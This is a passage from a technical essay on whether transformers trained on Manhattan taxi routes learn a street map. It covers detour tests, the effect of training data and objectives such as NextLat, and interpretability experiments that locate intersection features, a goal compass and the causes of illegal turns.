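A better control would be a program that has the correct street map but occasionally places the taxi at the wrong intersection, then continues legally from there. It should make these mistakes at the same rate as the model and in the same kinds of situations. If the algorithm drew an equally messy map from the program's rides, the flyovers would no longer count as evidence that the model lacks a correct map. If the program's map were clearly cleaner, such mistakes alone would not explain the model's errors.

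## Detours and the effect of training

A route generated entirely by a model only passes through places that the model's own predictions lead to. To test the models elsewhere, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, replacing some of the models' turns with other legal turns, and checked whether the models could still complete the ride. The models trained on shortest routes failed almost immediately, while the random-walk model performed well. Later experiments with longer training and other training objectives produced models that perform even better.

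### How the detour test works

The evaluator gives the model an origin and a destination from the held-out rides, and the model generates a route by greedy decoding. The evaluator replaces each proposed token with probability p. A random detour substitutes a random legal turn, and an adversarial detour substitutes the legal turn the model ranks lowest. The evaluator always leaves a legal route to the destination of under 100 moves, so a program with the true map would never fail.

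Suppose a model of the small city starts the ride from 1 to 4 with East and then proposes South. The evaluator replaces South with East, which takes the taxi to 3. The model now has to continue with "South, West, West, end" instead of "West, end".

The table gives the share of valid rides.

| Detours | Model | p = 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
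| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors go up to 0.05, which implies about 100 rides per score, so differences of a few points mean little.

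In the detour test, every street stays open, and each turn has a 1% chance of being overridden. The taxi can go around the block and take the turn it missed. The test therefore measures whether a model can continue a route after being diverted, not whether it can adapt to a changed map. Press accounts have described the experiment as closing streets, but closing 1% of Manhattan's streets would remove about 98 of them for the whole ride.

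### One override is usually enough

An override rate of 1% sounds low, but the shortest-path rides have about 38 directions. The chance that a ride of that length has no override is

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68,

which is almost exactly the shortest-path model's score. The model therefore seems to fail on nearly every ride with even one override. Some overrides don't change anything, because many intersections have only one exit, so the real detours must have been at least as damaging as this calculation suggests. The noisy-shortest-path model fits the same pattern. Its rides have about 51 directions, which gives 0.60, and it scored 0.52 and 0.64. At an override rate of 10%, the few rides that still succeed are probably short ones that escaped any override.

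Yet the shortest-path model finds the shortest route for 97% of new pairs when it generates the route from the beginning of a ride. In the small city, its training data could include the ride "3 4 S W W end", which has the moves the taxi needs after the detour to 3. But no shortest-path ride begins "1 4 E E", because that isn't the shortest way to 4. To recover, the model would have to treat "1 4 E E" the same way as "3 4". The compression test measures the same ability, and this model scored 0.10 on it.

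The detour score doesn't distinguish between a model that hasn't learned the streets around intersection 3 and one that fails to infer that the taxi is there. A useful control would be to restart the model after each override with the current intersection as the origin. If it then completed the ride, the earlier failure would not be due to streets it hadn't learned.

The random-walk model has an advantage in this test because random detours make a ride look more like the random walks it trained on and less like a shortest route. An override also hides any illegal turn it replaces, and at a 75% override rate the model chooses only about a quarter of the turns itself. But many overrides can leave the taxi far from its destination with few moves left.

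Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 rides with adversarial detours at 75% to see how this happens. The turn the random-walk model rates least likely almost always leads away from the destination, so after 60 moves the taxi was typically about 30 moves from it. The detours stop once the taxi has only just enough moves left to reach the destination, and the model then has to head back almost directly, which random walks seldom do. The model stopped at the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. Nearly three in ten failures involved no illegal turn, so a detour score measures route planning as well as knowledge of the streets.

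### Why random routes teach more

The random-walk model does much better than the noisy-shortest-path model, and the difference must come from the rides in their training data. Model size and the amount of training can't explain it, because the two models share an architecture and the noisy-shortest-path model processed more tokens.

One reason is that next-token training on shortest routes doesn't reward a model for knowing which turns are legal off those routes. On a random walk, any exit that could still lead to the destination in time might come next, so the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them. Training on random walks therefore rewards the model, at every visit to an intersection, for knowing all the streets that leave it.

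Random walks also make it harder for a model to predict turns without tracking the taxi. The origin and destination of a shortest-path ride determine the whole route, so in principle a model could predict each turn from those two tokens and the number of moves so far, without working out where the directions lead. This shortcut fails on random walks because, with 2.15 exits per intersection, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible walks of 49 moves from a single origin, and the model can only locate the taxi by using the directions. The collapse after a single override would be expected if the model relies on the shortcut, but also if it tracks the taxi poorly off its usual routes.

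Coverage matters as well, since the random walks start all over the city and use streets that shortest routes avoid.

The two Othello models show the same contrast. The model trained on random legal games has a compression score of 0.98, and the model trained on championship games has a score of 0.00. Strong players avoid most legal moves, just as shortest routes leave out most legal turns. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model's share of fully legal games fell from 1.00 to 0.66. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 0.05. The random-game model's share never fell below 0.96, even when they replaced half the moves with the ones it ranked lowest.

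The Othello comparison is confounded by the amount of training data, because the random-game model trained on 20 million games and far fewer championship games exist. Othello also has no destination, so an override can't leave the model short of time to reach one, as it can in a taxi ride.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

Changing the rides is one way to improve a model, and changing the training task is another. Teoh and colleagues kept the random-walk rides but added a second task to next-token prediction, which they call next-latent prediction, or NextLat. The model's hidden state h_t is the vector its last layer produces after t tokens. During training, a small extra network takes h_t and the next token x_{t+1} and predicts the next hidden state, h_{t+1}. The total loss is

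L = L_token + λ_h L_h + λ_KL L_KL.

L_token is the usual next-token loss. L_h measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states, and L_KL measures how much the next-token probabilities change if the predicted state replaces the actual one. For the taxi models, λ_h was 1 and λ_KL was 0.1. The small network also feeds its predictions back into itself to predict up to eight states ahead.

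Training treats the actual next state as a fixed target. Without this rule, the model could lower L_h by making all its hidden states more alike, which would make them easier to predict but less informative. After training, the transformer generates rides in the usual way, without the small network.

An ordinary transformer can use attention to look up earlier directions instead of carrying the taxi's location forward in its hidden state, but the small network has no access to earlier tokens. After "1 4 E" in the small city, it receives only the current hidden state and the next direction, South, and has to predict the hidden state for a taxi at 5 with destination 4. It can do this reliably only if that current hidden state contains the taxi's location and destination. In effect, the small network has to learn the automaton's transition function δ.

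Teoh and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of training. They call a vector b_t a belief state if it is as good as the whole history for predicting the rest of the sequence:

P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | x_1, …, x_t).

According to the theorem, h_t is a belief state if the model predicts the true next-token probabilities exactly from h_t and the small network predicts h_{t+1} exactly from h_t and x_{t+1}.

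The proof works backward from the end of the sequence. By the first condition, the hidden state before the final token is enough to predict that token. Suppose h_{t+1} is enough to predict everything after it. From h_t, the model can predict the next token, and the small network can then produce h_{t+1}. So h_t is also enough, and the same step applies back to the start. Predicting one state ahead is enough for the proof, and the longer predictions only provide more training signal.

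Like the result that exact next-token prediction implies recovery of the map, this theorem covers perfect models but not nearly perfect ones. It also does not guarantee that the state is compact. A hidden state that stored every direction of the ride would satisfy the definition, and two routes to the same corner could then have very different hidden states. Practical limits favor compact states, because extra details take up room in the vector and the small network has to predict them too. Teoh and colleagues found more compact hidden states with NextLat, with an effective dimension of about 53 compared with 160 for ordinary training.

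### Six passes instead of one

Teoh and colleagues trained each of their models for six passes over the random-walk rides, because performance had generally not leveled off after one. The original random-walk model had only one pass. Their transformers have 48 layers, like the original, but use vectors of 384 numbers instead of 1,600, for a total of 88 million parameters. They report that adding layers helped substantially and that widening the vectors made almost no difference.

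The NextLat paper compares its method with ordinary training and two other objectives, multi-token prediction and joint multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction adds extra layers that each predict a token further ahead from the same hidden state. Joint multi-token prediction gives each later prediction the true tokens in between, so the model learns which sequences of turns go together. Both predicted eight tokens beyond the next one. In theory, the joint method also produces belief states, but only if the probabilities of the next nine tokens determine everything that follows. Those tokens may reveal very little about a destination 40 moves away.

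| Training objective | Valid rides | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

A model given ordinary next-token training scored 85% with random detours, compared with 74% for the original random-walk model, but its test was easier. Teoh and colleagues used only pairs of places at most 50 moves apart by the shortest route, while the original limit was 100. They wanted to avoid penalizing models for poor planning on trips much longer than those in training.

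NextLat had the best or joint-best score on every measure, and its drawn map had fewer false edges, most of them local. The evidence that it improves on ordinary training is moderate. Teoh and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. If they used about 100 rides per model, as in the original detour test, the gap between 85% and 95% would be about 2.4 standard errors.

The other two objectives show that the measures can disagree. Multi-token prediction matched NextLat on detours, but its compression score was no better than ordinary training's. Joint multi-token prediction did about as well as ordinary training on detours, with half the compression score. Vafa and colleagues argued that their metrics were effective because the random-walk model did better on both the metrics and detours. That argument rests on three models that differ greatly, and the measures no longer agree when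 the models are more similar.

### The same models under a harder test

Beckmann and colleagues later tested the released versions of two of these small models, along with the three original ones. They used the original code for the detour and compression tests, with adversarial detours at 75%. The fourth column gives the share of stress rides without an illegal turn.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Stress rides on the graph | Adversarial detours | Compression |
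|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million | not reported | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 8.4 billion | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks, original | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, small, next token | 88 million | 28.4 billion | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Random walks, small, NextLat | 88 million | 28.4 billion | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

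The two small models scored lower here than in the earlier tests, with the same weights. Their detour scores fell from 85% to 77.5% and from 95% to 78.5%. Much of this drop probably comes from the switch to adversarial detours, since the same change lowered the original random-walk model's score by 23 points in Vafa and colleagues' table. The longer trips would also make the test harder.

Trip length probably explains much of the drop in compression too, from 0.65 to 0.523 and from 0.71 to 0.556. The original random-walk model's compression score falls steeply when the destination is far away, so a limit of 50 moves should raise it. An evaluator would have to rerun the tests with one change at a time to confirm this.

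It is harder to explain why NextLat's lead on detours shrank from ten points to one. Adversarial detours may cause failures that NextLat doesn't prevent, or the original lead may have been partly due to chance. It is also hard to explain why the original random-walk model scored 63.1% on adversarial detours here but only 51% when Vafa and colleagues tested it. The older figure has a standard error of five points, so chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. Beckmann and colleagues got a similar 63.6% in their larger run of 10,000 rides, so the newer figure is probably the better estimate.

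The original random-walk model and the small next-token model have almost identical compression scores, but the small model makes far fewer errors on stress rides and does 14 points better on detours. Beckmann and colleagues found that, for a single model, compression closely followed the rate of illegal turns as they moved the destination further away. The table shows that this relationship doesn't hold across models.

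### Data, training length, size and objective

The kind of ride a model trains on has the largest effect. On adversarial detours, the original random-walk model beats the noisy-shortest-path model by 63 points with the same architecture and less training. It is unclear which feature of the rides matters most, because the random walks differ from the noisy shortest paths in route shape, starting points and number of distinct rides. An experimenter could separate these effects by generating random walks from the real taxi pickups, or shortest routes between evenly spread places.

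The effect of training length is harder to isolate because the small random-walk models, which processed six times as many tokens as the original, also have about a seventeenth as many parameters and were trained in larger batches. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the longer training may partly explain why the small models do better.

They trained another small next-token model, and tests during training support this. Each step used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, so one pass through the 4.7 billion tokens takes about 72,000 steps.

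| Steps | Passes through the data | Stress rides on the graph | Adversarial detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 48.5% | 29.0% | 0.081 |
| 45,000 | 0.6 | 87.0% | 59.5% | 0.329 |
| 300,000 | 4.2 | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.484 |

After 0.6 passes, the small model did worse than the original random-walk model on all three measures. It did better than the original on stress rides and detours only after more training. The small models' lead therefore probably comes mostly from longer training, and the original model might have improved a good deal with five more passes. These results come from one run, though, and the table has no scores from exactly one pass.

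Some of the original random-walk model's failures may reflect unfinished training rather than a limit of next-token prediction. But Vafa and colleagues trained the shortest-path model until its performance on held-out rides began to worsen, then kept the best version, so more passes through the same rides would not have helped it.

The effect of model size is still unclear. For random walks, Vafa and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on held-out rides than the 89-million-parameter one, but the two models differ in both depth and width. The later small models are as deep as the large one but have only as many parameters as the small one. This design is consistent with Teoh and colleagues' finding that depth matters more than width for this task.

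The comparison of training objectives is the best controlled, because the models share the same rides, basic architecture and number of passes. Multi-token prediction is a partial exception because it needs extra layers during training. In tests with the original detour and compression code, replacing ordinary training with NextLat adds one point on detours and 0.033 on compression, far less than the effect of replacing shortest routes with random walks. It is an open question whether NextLat would help a model trained on shortest routes, which has far more room to improve.

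## Looking for the map inside the model

Most of the tests so far evaluate a model by the turns it outputs. Beckmann and colleagues looked instead for a street map in the activations of the large random-walk model. They report that the model represents nearly all of Manhattan's intersections and most of its streets, and that it uses its representation of the taxi's location to choose turns. The evidence is stronger for intersections than for streets. All of this evidence comes from one preprint, released in September 2026, but the code is public, so others can check it.

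Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple way to read it from the network's activations. They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. This excludes facts that the network obviously represents because it has to output them. They call a world model "causal" if the representation affects what the network does.

### A direction for each intersection

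Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

To find how the model represents an intersection v, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the residual stream over many visits to v. The visits came from rides with different origins, destinations and routes, so the average, c_v, mostly keeps what they have in common. They then subtracted the average over all intersections, c̄:

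u_v = c_v − c̄.

The result, called a difference-in-means feature, is the intersection feature for v. To read the taxi's location from a new activation, the evaluator finds the intersection whose average is nearest to it. This method is less flexible than a trained probe, which can use any combination of numbers that happens to predict the location.

At layer 18 of 48, choosing the intersection with the nearest average was correct at 99.7% of about 202,000 positions in held-out rides. A trained linear probe reached 98.1%. In a separate set of 6,000 rides, 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections that came up were decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, and the lowest accuracy for any intersection was 78%.

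The features also reflect where the intersections are. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear function from the features to latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections, then tested it on the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates, where 1 is perfect. The same procedure on an untrained network gave 0.534 and 0.474. These control scores are surprisingly high, probably because nearby intersections appear in rides with many of the same origins and destinations, and those tokens affect the averages even when the parameters are random. The result shows only that the layout can be read from the features. Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it.

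### Moving the taxi by editing the activations

Even if a location can be read from the model's residual stream, it may not affect the next turn the model predicts. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by changing the location in the residual stream and checking whether the predicted turn changed too. They call this edit "teleportation".

In the small city, the partial sequence "1 5 E" takes the taxi to intersection 2. Moving South from there leads to the destination, 5. Intersection 6 is also one move from 5, but the correct move from there is West. The experimenter subtracts the feature for 2 from the residual stream, adds the feature for 6, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now outputs West, the edit has worked, since West isn't legal at 2 and the model would be unlikely to output it without the edit.

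In Manhattan, they used the edit

h ← h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X,

where h is the residual stream, X is the taxi's true intersection and T is the new one. They made the edit once, at layer 11, right after the ride's first move. On 200 test scenes, the model chose the right move from the new location 93% of the time. It never did so without an edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersection features. Directions taken from a trained probe worked at most 59% of the time, although the probe read the location almost as well.

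Beckmann and colleagues chose the layer and strength on these 200 scenes, so the 93% is slightly inflated. They then ran the test on all 24,877 suitable scenes, which covered 4,202 intersections. The edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0%, and in every scene for 65.8%.

The 99.3% is weaker evidence than the 94.0%, because luck can more easily produce one success at an intersection than successes in most of its scenes. There are about six scenes per intersection, and if each one succeeded by luck 8% of the time, about 39% of intersections would have at least one success. An intersection with six scenes would almost never succeed in more than half of them by luck.

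This is good evidence that the model's representation of location affects its predictions. The test only covers taxis that have made one move and have one left. But adding the true intersection's feature after every move also raised the model's compression score, which suggests that the representation matters on longer rides too.

### Exits and streets

A list of places isn't a map. A street map also has to record which streets leave each intersection and where they lead.

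Beckmann and colleagues found each intersection's exits with the logit lens, which converts an activation from partway through the network into token scores using the step that normally follows the last layer. They applied it to each intersection's average activation at layer 31 and counted a direction as permitted if it received more than 1% of the probability. The permitted directions matched the true exits exactly at 99.4% of intersections, whereas always guessing the most common set of exits would be right at 9.6%.

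This result adds little to the behavioral tests. The model was trained to output the next turn, so it has to represent the exits in some form, and that representation doesn't count as emergent. Whether the model also represents where each street leads is more interesting, because the next turn doesn't reveal that. Beckmann and colleagues devised two tests for it.

The first is a steering test. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the origin, the destination and the taxi's position with averages from many rides, so that the result wouldn't depend on a particular route. They then added one intersection's feature at the taxi's position, gave the model a legal move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most at the next position. In the small city, after adding the feature for intersection 2, the move South should make the feature for 5 grow, and the move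 East should do the same for 3.

Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%. Random guessing would rank it first about once in 4,516 tries.

For the second test, Beckmann and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions. Each probe takes an activation from an ordinary ride and predicts the feature of the intersection that the taxi would reach by going in that direction, whether or not it goes there. They left a quarter of the starting intersections out of the training and tested the probes on those, so the probes could not rely on memorizing where each street leads and needed a rule that also works at new intersections. The probes picked the right next intersection in 89.2% of about 114,000 queries, while probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

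The steering test shows that a location and a move together produce the next location, but it puts the model in an artificial situation. The probes avoid this problem by reading activations from real rides, but they can't show that the model uses the information they detect.

These tests probably miss streets that the model has learned. If the scores measured the map itself, one street in ten would be wrong, and it would be hard to accept Beckmann and colleagues' description of the map as "highly faithful". A ride of 30 moves would avoid all the wrong streets only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the model's estimate of the taxi's location would soon be wrong unless the model had some way to correct it. Yet the correct location can be read from the model almost everywhere on ordinary rides. That accuracy over long rides may be the best evidence that the model has learned where the streets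 lead.

### Tracking the taxi from its recent positions

The model could recompute the current location at every step by adding up all the moves since the origin, or it could keep a running estimate and update it with each move. To find out which, Beckmann and colleagues erased the information about location at past positions in the ride and then tried to decode the current location.

On rides of 27 to 34 moves, this cut decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect. Subtracting the features for the past moves instead left accuracy at 99.0%. The model therefore relies much more on its earlier estimates of the taxi's location than on the list of directions.

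The model uses several of those past location estimates at once. Accuracy was 60.0% with only the most recent one, 91.7% with the last six, and 99.2% with the last twenty. The model depends on them more as the ride goes on. Without any of them, accuracy was 69.2% after two to four moves and 14.2% after 43 to 60.

The model uses attention to look back, as Teoh and colleagues feared a transformer would, but mainly at summaries it has already computed. After "1 4 E S" in the small city, it would combine location 2, stored at the East token, with the move South to get location 5.

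### A compass for the destination

Information about which turns are legal isn't enough to pick the one that leads to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate part of the activations, which they call the goal compass, for choosing that turn.

They sorted positions from training rides into 16 groups by the direction in which the destination lay. Before averaging each group, they subtracted the average for each intersection, so that the result would depend less on where the taxi was. If μ_b is the average for group b and θ_b is its direction, two weighted sums give the axes of a plane:

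v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

The angle of an activation within this plane gives the direction of the destination. On held-out rides, the median error was 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi's overall course was also off by a median of 18.1 degrees. The best possible route of 12 legal moves would have been off by about one degree, so the model follows the compass only roughly.

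They then removed the compass from the activations and counted how often a ride of up to 128 moves passed through its destination.

| Shortest distance to the destination, in moves | No edit | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal at every distance. The routes followed real streets but no longer reliably reached the destination. They reached close destinations more often, presumably because a wandering taxi is more likely to come across them.

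The model's knowledge of the streets and its sense of direction are therefore at least partly separate. At intersection 2 in the small city, the intersection feature would raise the scores of both East and South. If the destination is intersection 4, to the southwest, the compass would favor South.

The compass can't find every route. Suppose the taxi is at 2 and the destination is 6. The taxi should go East to 3 and then South to 6, because South from 2 leads to 5, and from there it has to go around the block. But 6 is exactly southeast of 2, so both turns fit the compass direction equally well.

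A further feature is active when the taxi is at its destination, and adding it elsewhere makes the end token the model's top prediction in at least 98% of cases. Another controls how direct the model's routes are. The random-walk model's routes are normally 3.7 times as long as the shortest one, but shifting this feature cut that to 1.26 times. The share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. Random walks rarely take such direct routes, so the model seems to have learned enough about the city to produce routes quite different from those it was trained on.

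### Thousands of intersections in a small space

The model stores 4,516 intersection features in 1,600 numbers, and Beckmann and colleagues found that just 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the features. A 244-dimensional space has at most 244 directions at right angles to one another, so the features have to overlap, which is called superposition.

On average, a feature is 48.1 degrees from its nearest neighbor. The cosine of that angle is 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also registers on the neighbor's feature at about two-thirds strength. This overlap usually does no harm, because a taxi is in only one place at a time and the true intersection registers most strongly, but it can cause errors when the true intersection's signal weakens.

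The overlaps follow a pattern in which intersections with the same set of exits tend to have similar features, even if they are in different parts of the city. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, after "affordance", a psychological term for an action a situation allows. Intersections 5 and 6 in the small city would be an example, since West is the only exit from both.

To measure this, they sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical exits and averaged the features in each group. For 91.4% of intersections, the feature was closest to its own group's average. However, each average includes the feature being compared with it, which makes a match more likely, especially in small groups. A stricter test is whether the single most similar feature belongs to an intersection with the same exits. It did in 61.0% of cases, which is still far above chance.

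Geography has a weaker effect. Among intersections with the same exits, the features of the closest pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the furthest pairs.

Next-token training favors this arrangement of intersections because places with the same exits call for similar predictions. *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) likewise suggests a close connection between the structure of the world that such models represent and the geometry of probability distributions.

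### Is the grouping a sign that the map is missing?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar grouping in other sequence models and drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that many facts can be read from a model's activations, and that a standard probe can't show which of them the model uses. They look instead at what a model learns from a small amount of new data, which they call its inductive bias.

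Their inductive-bias probe starts with a model trained on next-token prediction. The evaluator gives each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the model a little further on 100 labeled examples. The evaluator then checks which labels the model gives to other sequences. After repeating this for 100 sets of labels, the evaluator computes two quantities. If m_D(x) is the label that the model gives to sequence x after training on dataset D, they are

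R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | different states).

R-IB measures whether the model treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it treats them differently when they lead to different states. They resemble the compression and distinction tests, but they measure how a model learns a new task rather than which continuations it permits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

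They applied the method to Othello and to a much simpler world they call a lattice, in which an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions or stays put. Transformers trained on Othello chose a legal next token 99.9% of the time, and those trained on the lattice did so 100% of the time.

| World | Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Lattice | Trained on next tokens | 0.48 | 0.68 |
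| Othello | Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Trained on next tokens | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On Othello, next-token training made no difference to the first score and lowered the second. The lattice results are poor for a world with only five states. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary forward, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues then tested whether the models group states by their legal next tokens. On the lattice, the three middle positions allow the same moves, while one move is illegal at each end. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for different positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for positions with different legal moves. On Othello, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. All five kinds of network they tested had a gap in the same direction. They conclude that the models may rely on a coarser version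 of the state, which keeps the legal next moves but loses much of the rest.

The large random-walk model shows that a model can group states without merging them. The features of intersections with the same exits have an average cosine of only 0.234, or about 76 degrees, so they are different enough to tell apart. The model does keep them distinct, since the current location can be read from it almost everywhere.

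Both findings could hold for the same model. If the features for 5 and 6 are distinct but similar, a model that learns a label for 5 from a few examples will tend to give 6 the same label. Neither group ran the inductive-bias probe on the taxi models, but I expect the random-walk model would show the same gap. Such a gap would be a weakness in a model meant to learn new tasks about the city from little data, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks a map for giving directions.

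### The map depends on the training rides

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the other taxi models, choosing the best layer for each. The second column gives the share of intersections decoded correctly at least 90% of the time, and the third gives the share where teleportation worked in more than half of the scenes. The last column gives the typical error when they steered the model with its compass.

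| Model | Decoded | Teleportation | Streets (probes) | Exact exits | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
| Random walks, original | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° |
| Random walks, small, next token | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° |
| Random walks, small, NextLat | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° |

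All three random-walk models do well, and the two trained on shortest routes do badly on everything except compass direction. As in the detour test, the gap between the two large models must come from their training rides. A model that has learned routes between real pickups and dropoffs can apparently track direction well without having a clear map.

The exit scores are partly unfair to the first two models, because a direction counts only if the model gives it a probability of at least 3%, and shortest routes avoid many legal turns. The decoding scores don't have this problem, because a model could represent each intersection clearly whatever it predicts there.

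The decoding scores of 12.7% and 17.1% are far below the 91% and 92% from the original current-state probe. Beckmann and colleagues counted intersections instead of positions, used simple averages instead of a trained classifier, and used whichever layer worked best instead of the last one.

The choice of decoder explains much of the gap. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe decoded 92.3% of positions, close to the original result, while the nearest-average method decoded 53.9%. The model's activations therefore usually contain the taxi's location, but in a less tidy form than in the random-walk models.

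That experiment also shows why decoding alone is weak evidence, since a decoder can find a pattern that accompanies the location without finding the one that the model uses. The trained probe read the location much better than the simple averages did, but teleportation with its directions succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages. A third decoder read 69.6% of positions correctly but succeeded in only 4.5% of teleportations, barely more than the 2.5% without any edit.

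The shortest-path model has at least a partial causal representation of location. Averaged over all scenes, teleportation raised the rate of correct moves from 3.8% to 26.8%. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that an imperfect result like this could reflect a mixture of a world model and rules of thumb. They also allow for "local" world models, which work only in some situations. A map that works mainly along the usual shortest routes would fit both this model's good routes and its collapse after a single detour, though no one has tested that directly.

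### What the model learns first

Beckmann and colleagues also ran these tests while training their own small random-walk model. The steering column gives the share of streets for which the right next intersection was in the top five. The grouping column gives the share of features that were closest to the average for their own set of exits.

| Steps | Exact exits | Compass error | Decoded | Streets (probes) | Streets (steering) | Grouping |
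|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 18.9% | 62.6% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 20.5° | 21.8% | 34.4% | 27.6% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 98.3% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 18.6° | 95.1% | 72.4% | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 32.2% | 89.0% |

The model learns the exits and the compass first. After 3,000 steps, 1% of the training, it has the exact exits for 98% of intersections, but only about a fifth of intersections decode well. Beckmann and colleagues infer that the model first sorts intersections by their exits and then learns to tell apart those in the same group. The grouping score peaks early and then falls as the features spread out, which fits this account.

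At that early stage, the model closely resembles those that Vafa, Chang and colleagues describe. It has learned which moves are legal but little about which of several similar places it is in. Grouping by legal moves could be a sign of unfinished learning in some models and a harmless leftover from this stage in others.

The order of the columns depends partly on how the tests work. The test for exits uses each intersection's average activation, which smooths out the variation between visits, while the decoding test is scored on individual visits. There are also only 104 sets of exits to tell apart, compared with thousands of intersections. The order comes from a single run of the small model, so the large one may have learned differently.

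The results of the two street tests diverge late in training. Between 30,000 and 300,000 steps, the probes' accuracy rises from 72.4% to 82.6%, while the steering score falls from 59.3% to 32.2%. The small NextLat model has an even larger gap, at 94.8% for the probes and 17.5% for steering.

Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more than the steering test, because the model's routes keep improving and because NextLat training should encourage a model to learn where streets lead. They suggest that the steering test stops working well because it supplies only one past position, while a trained model normally relies on several. This is plausible given the results of erasing past positions, but they haven't tested it. Until someone repeats the steering test with a longer history of positions, the evidence that the small models use what they have learned about individual streets will be weaker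 than the evidence for the large one, which does well on both tests.

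## Tracing illegal turns to their cause

The large random-walk model has a good internal map, yet 8.5% of its stress rides leave the street graph. Beckmann and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the model's knowledge of the map from its tracking of the taxi's location. When the model's signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another intersection can take over, and the model may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. Experiments on the model's activations support this explanation for many of the illegal turns.

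### How a slip happens

Let v be the residual stream at layer 18 minus its overall average. Let e_T be the feature of the true intersection T, scaled to length one, and e_n the same for some other intersection n. Beckmann and colleagues call the signal for the true intersection the write:

w = v · e_T.

They treat most of the remaining activity as noise. Because the features overlap, a strong write also raises the score of other intersections. If c is the cosine between the two features and r is what remains of v after subtracting the write, the score of n is

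v · e_n = wc + r · e_n,

so n overtakes T when

r · e_n > w(1 − c).

A wrong intersection can therefore outscore the true one if the write is weak or the noise is large, and it needs less noise if its feature is similar to the true one's. When the write is 509, which Beckmann and colleagues use as the target in their repairs, noise has to add 178 to the score of a wrong intersection whose feature has a cosine of 0.65 with the true one's. When the write is 360, noise has to add only 126 (both amounts are calculated).

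Suppose the taxi is at intersection 5 in the small city, where West is the only exit. If the feature for 6 becomes the strongest, the model still outputs West, because West is also the only exit from 6. If the feature for 4 becomes the strongest instead, the model outputs North, which is illegal at 5.

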